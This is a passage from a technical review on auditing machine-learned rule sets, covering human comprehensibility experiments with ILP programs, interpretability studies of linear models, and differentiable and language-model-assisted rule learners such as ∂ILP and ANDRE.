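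Sometimes the checker needs background knowledge to get the right answer. The faulty train program fails a test of whether every accepted train has a long carriage, because nothing in the small database makes the three-wheeled carriage long. Three-wheeled carriages are always long in the actual data, and if the auditor adds this as a rule, the checker can derive that the property holds. The result then depends on the added rule being correct. More complicated background rules can also make the problem undecidable; *Conjunctive Query Containment and Answering under Description Logics Constraints* identifies both decidable and undecidable cases for non-recursive queries.

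Proxies for a forbidden attribute are harder to catch. The Florida lists do not mention race, so they would pass a test of whether changing only a person's race can change the prediction. To detect the racial disparity in their errors, the auditor has to compare error rates across groups, which requires data about real people as well as the rules.

Neural network verification has the same limit. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a chatbot should recognise when a user asks whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box around their points. A verifier must then prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof covers only the small network. If the language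 model places another rewording outside the box, the proof does not apply to it, and if it places an unrelated sentence inside, the verified network will misclassify that sentence.

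## What people can do with learned rules

A program can check a rule set only for properties somebody has thought to write down. To find a fault nobody expected, a person usually has to read the rules, which they may not understand. In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed judging learning systems by both their accuracy and how well people understand their output.

Michie set three criteria for learning systems. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data, and the strong criterion if it can also express what it has learned in explicit symbols, as ILP systems do. The ultra-strong criterion also requires that people who study the learned rules do better at the task than people who study only the training examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that AI systems for scientific research should aim for ultra-strong learning,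 because experiments can then measure how good an explanation is.

Experiments have tested whether readers can predict a model's output, apply its rules to do a task well, and notice when the model is wrong, and whether they find the rules plausible. A good result on one of these measures does not imply a good result on another. For example, someone can predict exactly what a faulty rule will output without noticing the fault, and a false rule can sound plausible. An auditor mainly needs to notice errors, but limiting model size has clearly improved only readers' ability to predict the output.

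### Reading programs with invented predicates

Schmid, Zeller and colleagues modelled their test in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* on school reading comprehension exercises. They define the comprehensibility of a program for a group of people as the average accuracy with which those people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly. In April 2016 they used this measure to test whether invented predicates, which Metagol relies on to keep its rules short, make a program easier to understand.

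The participants were 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had all taken a Prolog course. Each student read four programs about a family tree, which defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The programs called the target relation `p`, so students had to work out what it meant. Some versions also had an invented predicate, `p1`, which meant "parent". With it, the program for great-grandparent has one rule that applies `p1` three times in a row and two that define `p1` as father or mother, for a total of eight literals, compared with 32 without `p1`. Some students saw `q1` and `q2` in place of `father` and `mother`. The students answered seven questions about each program, such as whether `p` holds for two particular people.

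The invented predicate did not help in general. Students who had it scored about 1.6 points out of seven higher on great-grandparent, but only when they saw meaningless names and answered the questions before saying what the program meant. The p-value for that difference was 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With four programs and several combinations of conditions, one such result could easily be due to chance. Familiar names had a somewhat clearer effect. Students who saw `father` and `mother` scored higher on all four programs, although the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather, where it was 1.55 points.

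Schmid and colleagues also asked the students to give each program a meaningful name:

| Program | Students who named it correctly | Their average score | Average score of students who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 of 78 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who recognised the relation answered more questions correctly, but this does not prove that finding a name helps. Schmid and colleagues told some students to think of a name before answering, and this brought no general improvement. Perhaps students who are good at reading programs are better at both recognising the relation and answering questions about it.

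The ancestor program was the hardest. It was also the only recursive one, and the ability to learn recursive programs is an important reason to use Metagol. However, it always came last, so the students may have been tired.

Experience with Prolog seems to matter too. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, 13 answered every question correctly. About a third wrote notes on their question sheets, and some of these notes showed that they had named the predicates before answering, without being told to.

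In this test, the right answer to a question is whatever the program outputs, so a high score shows that a student can predict the output. The students could not have found a fault because all four programs were correct.

### Learning a relation from Metagol's rules

According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Muggleton and colleagues were the first to demonstrate ultra-strong learning in an experiment. They ran it in December 2016 with 43 Osnabrück students who knew Prolog but had not studied ILP.

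The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a fictional chemistry problem so that students could not rely on what they knew about families. They gave 22 students a set of facts and some positive and negative examples, and asked them to find the rule. Thirteen tried to write one down, and only one succeeded. The other 21 students then answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions correctly. After reading the rules that Metagol learned from the same examples, they averaged 5.24, a gain of about 1.7 standard deviations.

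Practice could have contributed to the gain, since these students took the test twice. But a second group, who saw Metagol's rules straight away and took the test once, averaged 4.33, which was not statistically significantly different from 5.24.

The first average probably understates what the students could do without the rules. Five of the seven questions had two possible answers and two had four, so a student who guessed every time would get three right on average. The students averaged less than that, presumably because they could also choose "don't know". Some of the gain may therefore come from students becoming more willing to answer. Both averages with the rules are still well above three.

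The experiment is good evidence that people can use a learned rule they could not have found themselves. But it compared having rules with having none, and did not include a longer rule set for the same relation, so it cannot show that people benefit from a limit on size.

### Rules that helped players and rules that harmed them

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, considered whether learned rules can make people worse at a task. They defined the effect of an explanation as the accuracy of people who studied it minus the accuracy of people who studied only the examples, so a negative result means the explanation did harm.

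Their system MIPlain, a relative of Metagol, learns how the first player, X, can force a win at noughts and crosses. Its background knowledge defines legal moves, won positions and the number of "pairs" each player has. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. MIPlain learned two rules for positions where X can win in two moves. Under these rules, X makes a move that leaves X with two pairs and the opponent with none. The opponent then cannot win on the next turn and can block only one of the pairs. The strategy for winning in three moves is longer, at seven rules by Ai and colleagues' count. X makes exactly one pair, the opponent has to block it, and X must then be able to win in two moves.

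Ai and colleagues first tried ordinary noughts and crosses with undergraduates at Imperial College, pupils at a German middle school and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The explanations had no consistent effect in any of the three groups. The researchers suggest that the adults already knew the game too well to improve, and that the amount of information overwhelmed the pupils.

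For the next trials, they disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands and win by holding three territories on one island or three with the same resource. It has the same structure as noughts and crosses, but few players are likely to recognise this.

Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and took a second test with rotated and reflected versions of the first 15. During training, everyone found out which of two moves was correct. Half also saw explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers translated from MIPlain's rules with some manual adjustments. The main analysis covered 58 Mechanical Turk workers whose scores on the first test were close to average, 29 from each group.

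The explanations made no significant difference for positions that a player could win in one move. For wins in two moves, people who saw the explanations scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.028). For wins in three moves, people's scores fell after they saw the explanations (p = 0.005).

The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. The result for three moves remains significant after a common correction for making three comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, but the result for two moves does not. A smaller trial with students at the University of Bamberg could not settle the question because its main analysis covered only nine people, two of whom received no explanations.

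### How complex a helpful rule can be

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window, which sets two limits on a learned program. They predict that a program will do harm if it exceeds the first limit and bring no benefit if it fails to meet the second.

The first limit is on the size of the hypothesis space. Ai and colleagues assume that people learn a concept by searching through possible rules, as a program does, and can search only a small space. They calculate the size of the space as Cropper and Tourret did for Metagol. Participants' written descriptions of their strategies suggested that the Mechanical Turk workers could handle two rules and the students four. With MIPlain's four templates and two predicates, one for moves and one for pairs, two rules give a space of 1,024 programs and four rules give 1,048,576. Winning in three moves takes seven rules,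 which give a space of about 34 billion. On this account, people learned only part of the strategy, and this made them play worse than if they had learned none of it.

The second limit is on the effort of using a rule. Ai and colleagues measure this effort by adding up the sizes of all the statements a person has to evaluate, counting one for each predicate, each variable and each square of the board. Finding one legal move adds up to 34: 12 for the question, 21 for the answer, which includes the board before and after the move, and 1 for the result. A rule can help only if using it takes less effort than working out the move from the basic rules of the game. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, because following it just means finding a winning move. The rule for winning in two moves does save effort, because the player can count pairs instead of imagining the opponent's replies.

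The idea of a window fits the results, but Ai and colleagues estimated the first limit from the same experiment it is meant to explain. The size of the rules also varied with the difficulty of the positions. None of the participants gave a high-quality description of how to win in three moves, whether or not they had seen the explanations. To separate rule size from difficulty, an experimenter could explain the same positions with a shorter and a longer program. Two such programs already exist, but Ai and colleagues compared them only in theory. An earlier system called MIGO learned to win without using pairs, and its rules take more effort to apply.

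If they are right, designers may have set their limits too high. Ai and colleagues mention an early ILP system for chess endgames that allowed five to nine rules per predicate, based on an estimate of human short-term memory. Their own estimates are two and four. Their account also suggests that the choice of background knowledge may matter as much as a cap on the number of rules. The rules for winning in two moves are easy to use because the researchers supplied a predicate for pairs.

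One possible remedy is to teach long programs in parts. Ai and colleagues suggest starting with short explanations of subgoals, and *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) applies the cognitive window to people who learn several concepts in sequence. A language model could also write the explanations, which would avoid translating rules by hand, but a fluent translation makes a program ultra-strong only if readers perform better after reading it. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that such explanations did not yet suffice to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about.

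### Layout, length and new concepts

Outside ILP, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared three kinds of model in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*. They gave inexperienced users classification problems to answer using the models. People who used decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with their outcomes, answered more accurately, quickly and confidently than people who used trees or rules. Users also found tables the easiest to use. A table can express the same classifier as a tree or a set of rules, so layout can affect comprehension even when the hypothesis space stays the same.

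The order of rules can also matter. In 2016, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec compared decision lists, such as those CORELS learns, with decision sets, in which each rule applies independently of the others. People answered questions about decision sets more quickly and accurately, and their written descriptions of a class were three times as accurate with a set as with a list. This counts against CORELS, although the order of the rules makes no difference in its Florida list.

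Two related studies looked at which features make a decision set hard to use. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), participants verified an output against a set of rules. The researchers varied the number of lines, the number of terms in the output, how often conditions were repeated and how many new concepts the rules introduced. For instance, one set defined an alien as "windy" if it was coughing or checking the news, then used "windy" in later rules. The researchers expected new concepts to slow people down, because each definition is an extra line to consider.

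In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage and colleagues (2019) tested whether naming a recurring combination of conditions saves time compared with writing it out in long rules. They found that new concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did.

A named concept in these rules, like an invented predicate in a logic program, shortens the text, but the reader has to learn what it means. That may be why Schmid and colleagues found so little benefit from `p1`, even where it reduced the program from 32 literals to eight. So a learner that minimises the number of literals may produce a shorter program that is no easier to read. Metagol's short templates could even make its programs harder to read, because they force it to invent more predicates.

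Verifying an output is closer to an audit than predicting it is, but it only shows whether the system followed its rules. If the rules are wrong, an output can pass the check and still be a mistake.

### Whether short rules seem more plausible

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) reports five crowdsourcing experiments in which people did not always find shorter rules more plausible. Participants saw pairs of rules from machine learning systems, typically one shorter and one longer, and the researchers related each rule's plausibility to its length and to the importance of its conditions. Most rule learners are designed to favor short rules, and the experiments tested whether users prefer them too, as designers often assume.

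This makes sense if people treat each condition as a reason. One rule might predict a new charge for anyone with more than three priors, and another might also require the person to be under 25. The second may be more convincing because it gives two reasons, although it applies to fewer people and may be no more accurate.

Designers who want users to accept a model might therefore add conditions to its rules. An auditor has no reason to want these extra conditions, because a plausible rule can still be wrong and readers may examine it less carefully. People's opinions of a model can also differ from how they use it. In one experiment on house prices, participants said they were more confident in a simple model with a visible formula than in a complex model whose formula was hidden, but they followed both equally closely.

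### Noticing when a model is wrong

That experiment belongs to the series of tests most relevant to auditing. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

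The models were linear formulas rather than rules. The simple one started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The complex one used six more features, such as the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the prediction, but everyone could see all eight features of each apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose apartments that both models gave the same rounded price, with one exception, so that any difference between the groups would come from how the model looked.

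In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who saw the simple formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately, while people who saw the complex formula did worse than those who saw no formula.

This is the clearest evidence that a limit on size helps readers, because the two formulas led to the same prices and differed mainly in length. But participants did not follow the simple, visible model more closely than the complex, hidden one. They would have been more accurate on ordinary apartments if they had copied the model.

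The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a serious mistake by the model. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Neither model accounted for how unusual this was, and each priced the apartment $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. A participant who noticed the problem should have given a much lower estimate than the model.

People who saw a formula corrected the price less than people who did not. The two models gave different prices only for the other unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms. For that apartment, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people departed from the model, but people who saw it made larger errors in their final estimates. A group with no model did worse than the others on ordinary apartments but better on this one.

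The later experiments tested possible explanations. The table gives the results for the apartment with three bathrooms:

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people who saw a formula correct the price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 999 | People first gave their own estimates | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
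| 4, without a warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's prediction | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

The second experiment showed that unfamiliarity with New York prices was not the cause. In the third, participants estimated all the prices before they knew they would see a model, and the disadvantage disappeared.

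Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is information overload, in which people busy with a formula may overlook something odd about the apartment. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen or written down. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own estimate. People who knew the simple formula correctly guessed that the model would give a high price, which may have pulled their own estimate up. People who saw no formula often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they started from a lower number.

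Anchoring on one's own guess cannot be the whole explanation. Participants in the fourth experiment did not guess the model's prediction, but those who saw the formula still corrected the price less when they were given no warning. Warning participants about the unusual layout improved everyone's estimates and removed the difference between the groups, which is consistent with information overload.

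The number of features had no strong effect on how well people corrected the model's mistakes, so the fourth experiment used only the simple model. Its formula has two terms, about as short as a useful model can be, but it still seems to have distracted people from the apartment.

### Does the result apply to audits of rules?

One reply is that the participants were asked to estimate prices, not to audit the model for faults. An auditor would study the formula and might ask how it would price an apartment with many bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this when they prepared the experiments. They could see from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments accordingly. They note that such cases would have been harder to find if the model had been hidden.

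Transparency may therefore help someone who examines a model before anyone uses it, even if it distracts the people who use it later. In court, for example, a judge with a defendant's file and a short rule list is in much the same position as the participants with an apartment and a formula. Seeing the list might make the judge less likely to notice something unusual in the file.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested one type of model in one domain, and they acknowledge that rule lists, decision trees or expert users might give different results. A reader can apply a short rule without multiplying and adding, so a rule may be less distracting than a formula. But a reader of a CORELS list still has to track which conditions have failed, and a logic program with invented predicates may require more effort than a two-term formula.

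A third objection is that the researchers used people's price estimates to judge whether they had detected a mistake, and some people may have noticed the odd layout but corrected for it too little. This probably happened to some extent, since participants who saw any model gave higher estimates for the unusual apartments than participants who saw no model. But many participants probably had not noticed the layout, because the warning would have made little difference if everyone already had.

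Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that users make their own prediction before they see the model's, that the system warn them about unusual cases, and that it hide the model's internal workings until they ask to see them. Their third and fourth experiments give some support to the first two suggestions, but they did not test hiding the model's workings. All three suggestions are for people who judge individual cases, and are of little help to someone who has to approve a rule set before its release.

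None of these experiments gave readers a faulty rule set and asked them to find the fault. Metagol's faulty train program would make a suitable test. Half the readers could get the three-rule version with its invented predicates, and the other half the equivalent single rule, which accepts any train with a three-wheeled carriage. Everyone would also get a description of the trains the program should accept, and would have to find a train it accepts by mistake. Since both versions accept the same trains, any difference in success or speed would come from how the program is written.

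## Neural systems that output rules

The learners described so far try combinations of conditions, and most need facts already written as symbols. Neural networks can learn from images and from data with some wrong labels, but people can't read rules directly from their weights. Some researchers have tried to combine the two approaches by training neural networks to produce sets of rules. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) presented an early system of this kind, ∂ILP (differentiable ILP), which later papers still use for comparison.

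### A weight for every pair of rules

∂ILP first generates all the rules that fit the user's templates, then learns how much weight to give them. Its templates are looser than Metagol's because they specify only how many variables a rule may have besides those in its head, and whether its body uses predicates that the program defines. The user also specifies the invented predicates, how many arguments each takes, and the number of inference steps. Every rule has exactly two conditions, no predicate takes more than two arguments, and no rule can refer to a particular object.

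In one of Evans and Grefenstette's examples, the known facts are links from a to b, b to c and c to d. The target q holds for two objects if a chain of links leads from the first to the second:

```
q(X,Y) :- p(X,Y).
q(X,Y) :- p(X,Z), q(Z,Y).
```

The first template allows only the variables X and Y and the predicate p. There are four possible conditions and ten ways to choose two of them, counting repeats. Two of these leave out X or Y, so eight rules remain. The one-condition rule above counts as a rule with the same condition twice. The second template adds the variable Z and requires q in the body, which gives 58 rules. ∂ILP learns one weight for each pair of rules, one from each template, for a total of 8 × 58 = 464 weights.

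The same counting works for any number e of two-argument background predicates. The first template then gives 7e² + e rules and the second gives 41e + 17:

| Background predicates | First template | Second template | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 58 | 464 |
| 2 | 30 | 99 | 2,970 |
| 5 | 180 | 222 | 39,960 |
| 10 | 710 | 427 | 303,170 |

When there are many predicates, doubling them multiplies the number of weights by almost eight. Using one weight per rule would require far fewer, only 66 in the first row. Evans and Grefenstette tried that first, but the system got stuck on harder tasks.

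### Learning by gradient descent

∂ILP converts the weights into probabilities that add up to 1. It gives every possible statement about the objects, such as q(a,c), a truth value between 0 and 1. Known facts start at 1 and everything else at 0.

In each inference step, the system applies all pairs of rules at once. To evaluate a rule, it multiplies the truth values of the two conditions, and if several objects could stand for Z, it uses the one that gives the highest product. It takes the higher value from the two rules in a pair, then averages these values over all pairs, weighted by the pairs' probabilities. If a statement had the value x and the new result is y, its value becomes x + y − xy.

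Suppose the correct pair has probability 0.9 and the other pairs derive nothing. After one step, q(a,b), q(b,c) and q(c,d) each have the value 0.9. After two steps, q(a,c) has the value 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.81. After three steps, q(a,d) has the value 0.9 × 1 × 0.81 = 0.729.

The system compares these values with the labels of the examples to measure its error. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. This is gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. After 6,000 rounds, ∂ILP extracts every rule with a probability above 0.1, a threshold that Evans and Grefenstette chose arbitrarily.

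### Results on standard tasks

Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP on 20 small tasks about arithmetic, lists, family trees and graphs. They ran each task 200 times from different random weights, and counted a run as successful if the trained model made almost no error on new data. All the runs succeeded on 11 tasks. The hardest task was to recognise multiples of 3, where 10% of runs succeeded. One of them produced these rules:

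```
target(X) :- zero(X).
target(X) :- target(Y), pred1(Y,X).
pred1(X,Y) :- succ(X,Z), pred2(Z,Y).
pred2(X,Y) :- succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y).
```

Here `succ` maps each number to the next, so `pred2` adds two and `pred1` adds three. ∂ILP learned these rules from the numbers 0 to 6, but they are correct for every number. By contrast, a standard neural network trained on the numbers from 100 to 1024 failed on numbers below 100.

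Metagol solved 17 of the 20 tasks within a 24-hour limit. On the other three, it looped endlessly because a recursive template met a cycle in the data. ∂ILP cannot loop this way because it runs a fixed number of inference steps.

Memory is ∂ILP's main limit. By Evans and Grefenstette's formulas, the example with four objects needs space for about 276,000 numbers. With ten background predicates and 100 objects, the same two templates would need space for about 10 trillion, or 40 terabytes at four bytes each. Evans and Grefenstette therefore left out the larger standard datasets and predicates with three arguments.

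### What gradient descent gives up

Metagol and Popper can search their whole space and report that it contains no solution. ∂ILP cannot do this because gradient descent can end in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error but a very different set of weights would reduce it. Cropper and Morel list ∂ILP among the systems that learn optimal programs, but the failed runs show that it does not guarantee this in practice.

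Evans and Grefenstette deal with failed runs by running the system many times, perhaps 100, and keeping the model with the lowest error on the training data. If one run in ten succeeds, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one success. But the user does not know the success rate on a new task. If every run fails, the templates may exclude all solutions, or the search may have missed one they allow.

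The way the system calculates "and" also affects how often it succeeds. When Evans and Grefenstette used the smaller of two truth values instead of their product, the success rate fell from 100% to 44% on one task about even numbers but rose from 14% to 35% on multiples of 5. The candidate rules were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the search.

∂ILP still has a language bias, because every rule it reads off fits the templates. No rule can mention a particular object, so the system cannot simply memorise its examples. Evans and Grefenstette therefore consider it safe to choose between runs by their training error.

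### Wrong labels and images

Evans and Grefenstette swapped some positive and negative examples in six of the tasks. With 10% of the labels wrong, the mean squared error stayed at zero on four tasks and rose to 0.005 and 0.065 on the other two. With 20% wrong, it ranged from 0.005 to 0.171. Cropper and Morel list Aleph and ILASP as able to handle noise too, so Evans and Grefenstette are too broad in presenting this as an advantage over traditional ILP, which they say fails as soon as one label is wrong.

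∂ILP can also learn from images. Evans and Grefenstette connected it to a network they had already trained to recognise handwritten digits. For a picture of a 2, this network might give 2 a probability of 0.8 and split the rest between 4 and 5, and ∂ILP uses these probabilities as truth values. In one task, the system learned the less-than relation from pairs of pictures, each labelled only with whether the first number was smaller than the second.

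The researchers then removed all examples of certain number pairs from training. The training data might include examples showing that 2 is less than 3 and 3 is less than 4, for instance, but none comparing 2 with 4. ∂ILP still performed well with 70% of the pairs missing, while an ordinary neural network got steadily worse as more pairs were removed.

### When the rules differ from the trained model

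The success rates and errors above are for the weighted model. The rules a person reads are a simplified copy of it and can give different answers.

One cause is the fixed number of steps. If the chain of links in the earlier example continues from d to a fifth object, e, the two correct rules imply q(a,e). But the model needs four steps to derive q(a,e), so after three steps it still wrongly assigns it a value of 0.

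The threshold can cause errors in either direction. Suppose only one pair of rules derives a particular statement, and that pair has a probability of 0.15. If both rules depend only on known facts, the statement's value after three steps is 1 − 0.85³, or about 0.39, which is closer to false than true. But the rules are above the threshold, so the program that ∂ILP extracts derives the statement as true. In the other direction, eleven pairs with no rules in common might each have a probability of 0.09. Together they could make a statement almost certain in the model, yet none of their rules would appear in the program.

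On tasks with correct labels, successful runs put nearly all the probability on one choice of rules, so the threshold does not matter. Wrong labels tend to spread the probability over more rules, so we cannot infer how accurate the extracted rules would be from ∂ILP's low errors on mislabelled data. Someone who wants to rely on the rules can test them separately and use them in place of the model. Otherwise, a containment test or any other check on the rules applies to a different program from the one making the decisions.

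Even an accurate copy can mislead a reader if the network has also learned what the symbols stand for. In a further experiment, Evans and Grefenstette let the system learn to turn features of an image into a number. When the task was to recognise that one number comes just before another, it mapped a picture of 0 to 9, a picture of 1 to 8, and so on, so it could use "next number" to mean "previous number". The rule was right for the task, but anyone who assumed the symbol 9 meant a picture of a 9 would read it backwards.

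### Later differentiable learners

*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) removes both the templates and the weights on pairs. For each rule and candidate condition, it learns three weights, which decide whether the rule includes the condition, includes its negation or leaves it out. Ten two-argument predicates and three variables give 90 candidate conditions, so two rules need 3 × 90 × 2 = 540 weights, compared with more than 300,000 in ∂ILP for ten background predicates. The comparison is rough because ∂ILP's second template also allows recursion.

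In ANDRE, Sharifi and colleagues also replace the product of the conditions' truth values with an average that gives more weight to lower values. If ten conditions each have a truth value of 0.9, the product is only 0.35, although all ten are probably true, while the average is 0.9. A setting called β controls how strongly the lowest values count. If nine conditions are true and one is false, the average is 0.06 when β is 5, but 0.77 when β is 1. A low β could therefore make ANDRE treat a rule as nearly satisfied when one of its conditions fails, which the extracted rule would not allow. Sharifi and colleagues note that a high β can make training unstable.

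In tests on standard ILP tasks, large knowledge bases and artificial data with wrong labels, ANDRE reportedly predicted as well as or better than earlier methods, and it recovered correct rules much more reliably than earlier differentiable learners when the labels were noisy. However, each example has to supply a truth value for every candidate condition, so there is no obvious way to add an invented predicate. ∂ILP can invent predicates, but only those whose number of arguments the user has declared.

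*Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) also replaces pairs of rules with a more compact form. The method represents a program as a table of numbers, with a row for each rule and a column for each possible condition. It learns the program from pairs of states, where the program must turn the first state into the second.

*ADVENT* (2026) uses a language model to invent predicates. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) leaves the invention to the rule learner and uses a language model to name the resulting predicates. Familiar names seemed to help the students in Schmid and colleagues' experiment, but those names were correct. A plausible wrong name could hide a fault from a reader who does not check the definition.

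### Language models that propose rules

A language model can also write candidate rules for a symbolic program to test. A system by Benterki and colleagues that works this way solved all 30 of its benchmark tasks. In each round, the model proposes three hypotheses. If the best one covers some positive examples and no negative ones, the system keeps its useful rules and prompts the model for more to cover the remaining positive examples. Like Progol, it can therefore keep a rule that a better set would not need, although it later prompts the model for a simpler version.

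The models might have relied on the meaning of names such as `parent`, so Benterki and colleagues repeated the tasks with names such as `p1`. All three models still solved every task, but they needed 1.9 to 2.6 rounds on average, up from 1.4 to 1.7. On the hardest task, they needed 11 to 17 rounds instead of 1 to 7. This is fairly good evidence that the names were not essential. But all the tasks came from Popper's public benchmark, so the models may have seen similar solutions in training, and renaming leaves the structure of a task unchanged.

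A model's prior knowledge can make up for missing examples. One task was to learn Andersen's analysis, a standard method for working out which memory locations a program's variables may refer to. The task had no negative examples, so the data could not rule out overly general rules. Popper guarantees a smallest solution, but the smallest rules that fit the examples were not the right ones. Its solution relied on coincidences in the data and would fail on larger programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the four textbook rules at once. But GPT 5.4 Pro damaged a correct rule when the system prompted it to simplify its answer, and the damaged rule still passed the test.

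### Language models that choose the predicates

Yang, Wu and Yue (2025), in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, use a language model to set the bounds of the hypothesis space and leave the search to a symbolic solver. The model reads a few of the training texts and writes a list of predicates, with their types and limits on the size of rules. A second model checks whether the list leaves out an important concept, and the two models can repeat this for up to five rounds. Another model then translates all the texts into facts. Finally, the solver, MaxSynth, searches for the rule set that best balances size and errors.

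Yang and colleagues tested this on two artificial tasks. In Shoes, the system had to learn which shoes are suitable for business from descriptions of features such as colour and material. In Zendo, it had to learn a rule about coloured pieces and their arrangement. The researchers generated each dataset of 100 texts, half of them positive, from two hidden rules. They kept 20 texts for testing and randomly flipped 10% of the training labels. They repeated this with three datasets and four language models.

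For comparison, they used two methods in which the language model writes the hypotheses itself. HypoGeniC states them in ordinary language, while Iterative Hypothesis Refinement can also write them as code. The table shows the range of accuracy across language models:

| Method | Shoes | Zendo |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 87.9–88.3% | 76.7–81.3% |
| Iterative Hypothesis Refinement | 95.0–98.3% | 46.7–60.0% |
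| HypoGeniC | 51.7–83.3% | 46.7–73.3% |

(Iterative Hypothesis Refinement has results for only three of the models.)

Yang and colleagues' system had the best average, but on Shoes it was clearly worse than Iterative Hypothesis Refinement. Its advantage came from Zendo, where the rules involve relations between objects. Its results also varied little from one language model to another, perhaps because the solver did most of the rule learning once it had suitable predicates. With only 20 test texts per dataset, small differences are unreliable. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also much weaker than those of 2026, so methods that rely on a language model to write the rules might do better with newer ones.

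When a language model chooses the predicates, a solver that searches the whole space is still complete, but only for the space those predicates define. One rule that Yang and colleagues' system learned for Zendo requires a small blue piece that touches a red one, and it expresses touching with the predicate `contact`.

If the language model had left out `contact`, the solver could still learn that the scene must contain a small blue piece and a red piece. This rule covers every scene that the correct rule covers, and some where the two pieces do not touch. MaxSynth might accept it and treat the extra scenes as wrong labels. The user would have little reason to suspect the rule, since some labels really are wrong. With correct labels, Popper would report that the space contains no solution, so the user would at least know that something is missing.

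The critic is meant to prevent such omissions, but it is also a language model and may overlook the same concept. Yang and colleagues' experiment was not a hard test of this, because they generated the texts from known predicates, and the sentences mention the relevant properties directly. Real reports may omit the property that matters.

One precaution is to ask for several lists of predicates and combine them. Adding predicates never removes a solution from the space, but it makes the search harder. With three variables and at most two conditions per rule, going from ten two-argument predicates to twenty raises the number of possible rules from 36,855 to 146,610. An expert can also check the list for missing concepts before the search begins. This check works for Yang and colleagues' system because the solver can use only the predicates on the list. It is less useful for Benterki and colleagues'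 system, whose models also use undeclared operations, such as a test in one Zendo task that two objects are different.

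## Neural networks restricted to a readable form

∂ILP and the systems built on language models all produce logical rules. Some researchers instead keep a neural network as the final model and restrict it during training so that people can follow what it computes. They have mostly worked on transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

A transformer stores a long list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence and updates the lists layer by layer. Attention heads move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers transform each token's numbers separately. In an ordinary transformer, every head and feed-forward layer can use any mixture of these numbers and add its result to all of them, so a single number rarely has a meaning of its own.

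### Transformers that convert into Python

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) limited what each part of a transformer may read, compute and write. Their network stores information in separate variables instead of mixing it together in one list. It starts with two variables for each position, the token and the position number. Each attention head or feed-forward layer reads a fixed choice of variables and writes its result as a new variable, leaving the old ones unchanged.

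An attention head in this network compares one variable at the current position with one variable at the other positions. A table maps each value of the first variable to the single value of the second that counts as a match. The head then copies a variable from the closest matching position, or from the start of the sequence if nothing matches. Another kind of head counts the matches. Each feed-forward layer is a lookup table with two inputs, so if each input has eight possible values, the table has 64 entries.

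In one small task, the input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the network has to give the number that followed the same letter earlier. After a1b2b2a, the answer is 1. Friedman and colleagues trained a network with two heads, one after the other. The earlier head learned to copy the previous token to each position. The later head learned a table that amounts to this code, with a variable renamed for clarity:

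```
if token == "a": return previous == "a"
if token == "b": return previous == "b"
```

At the final a, this head looks for a position whose previous token is a, finds the 1 and copies it.

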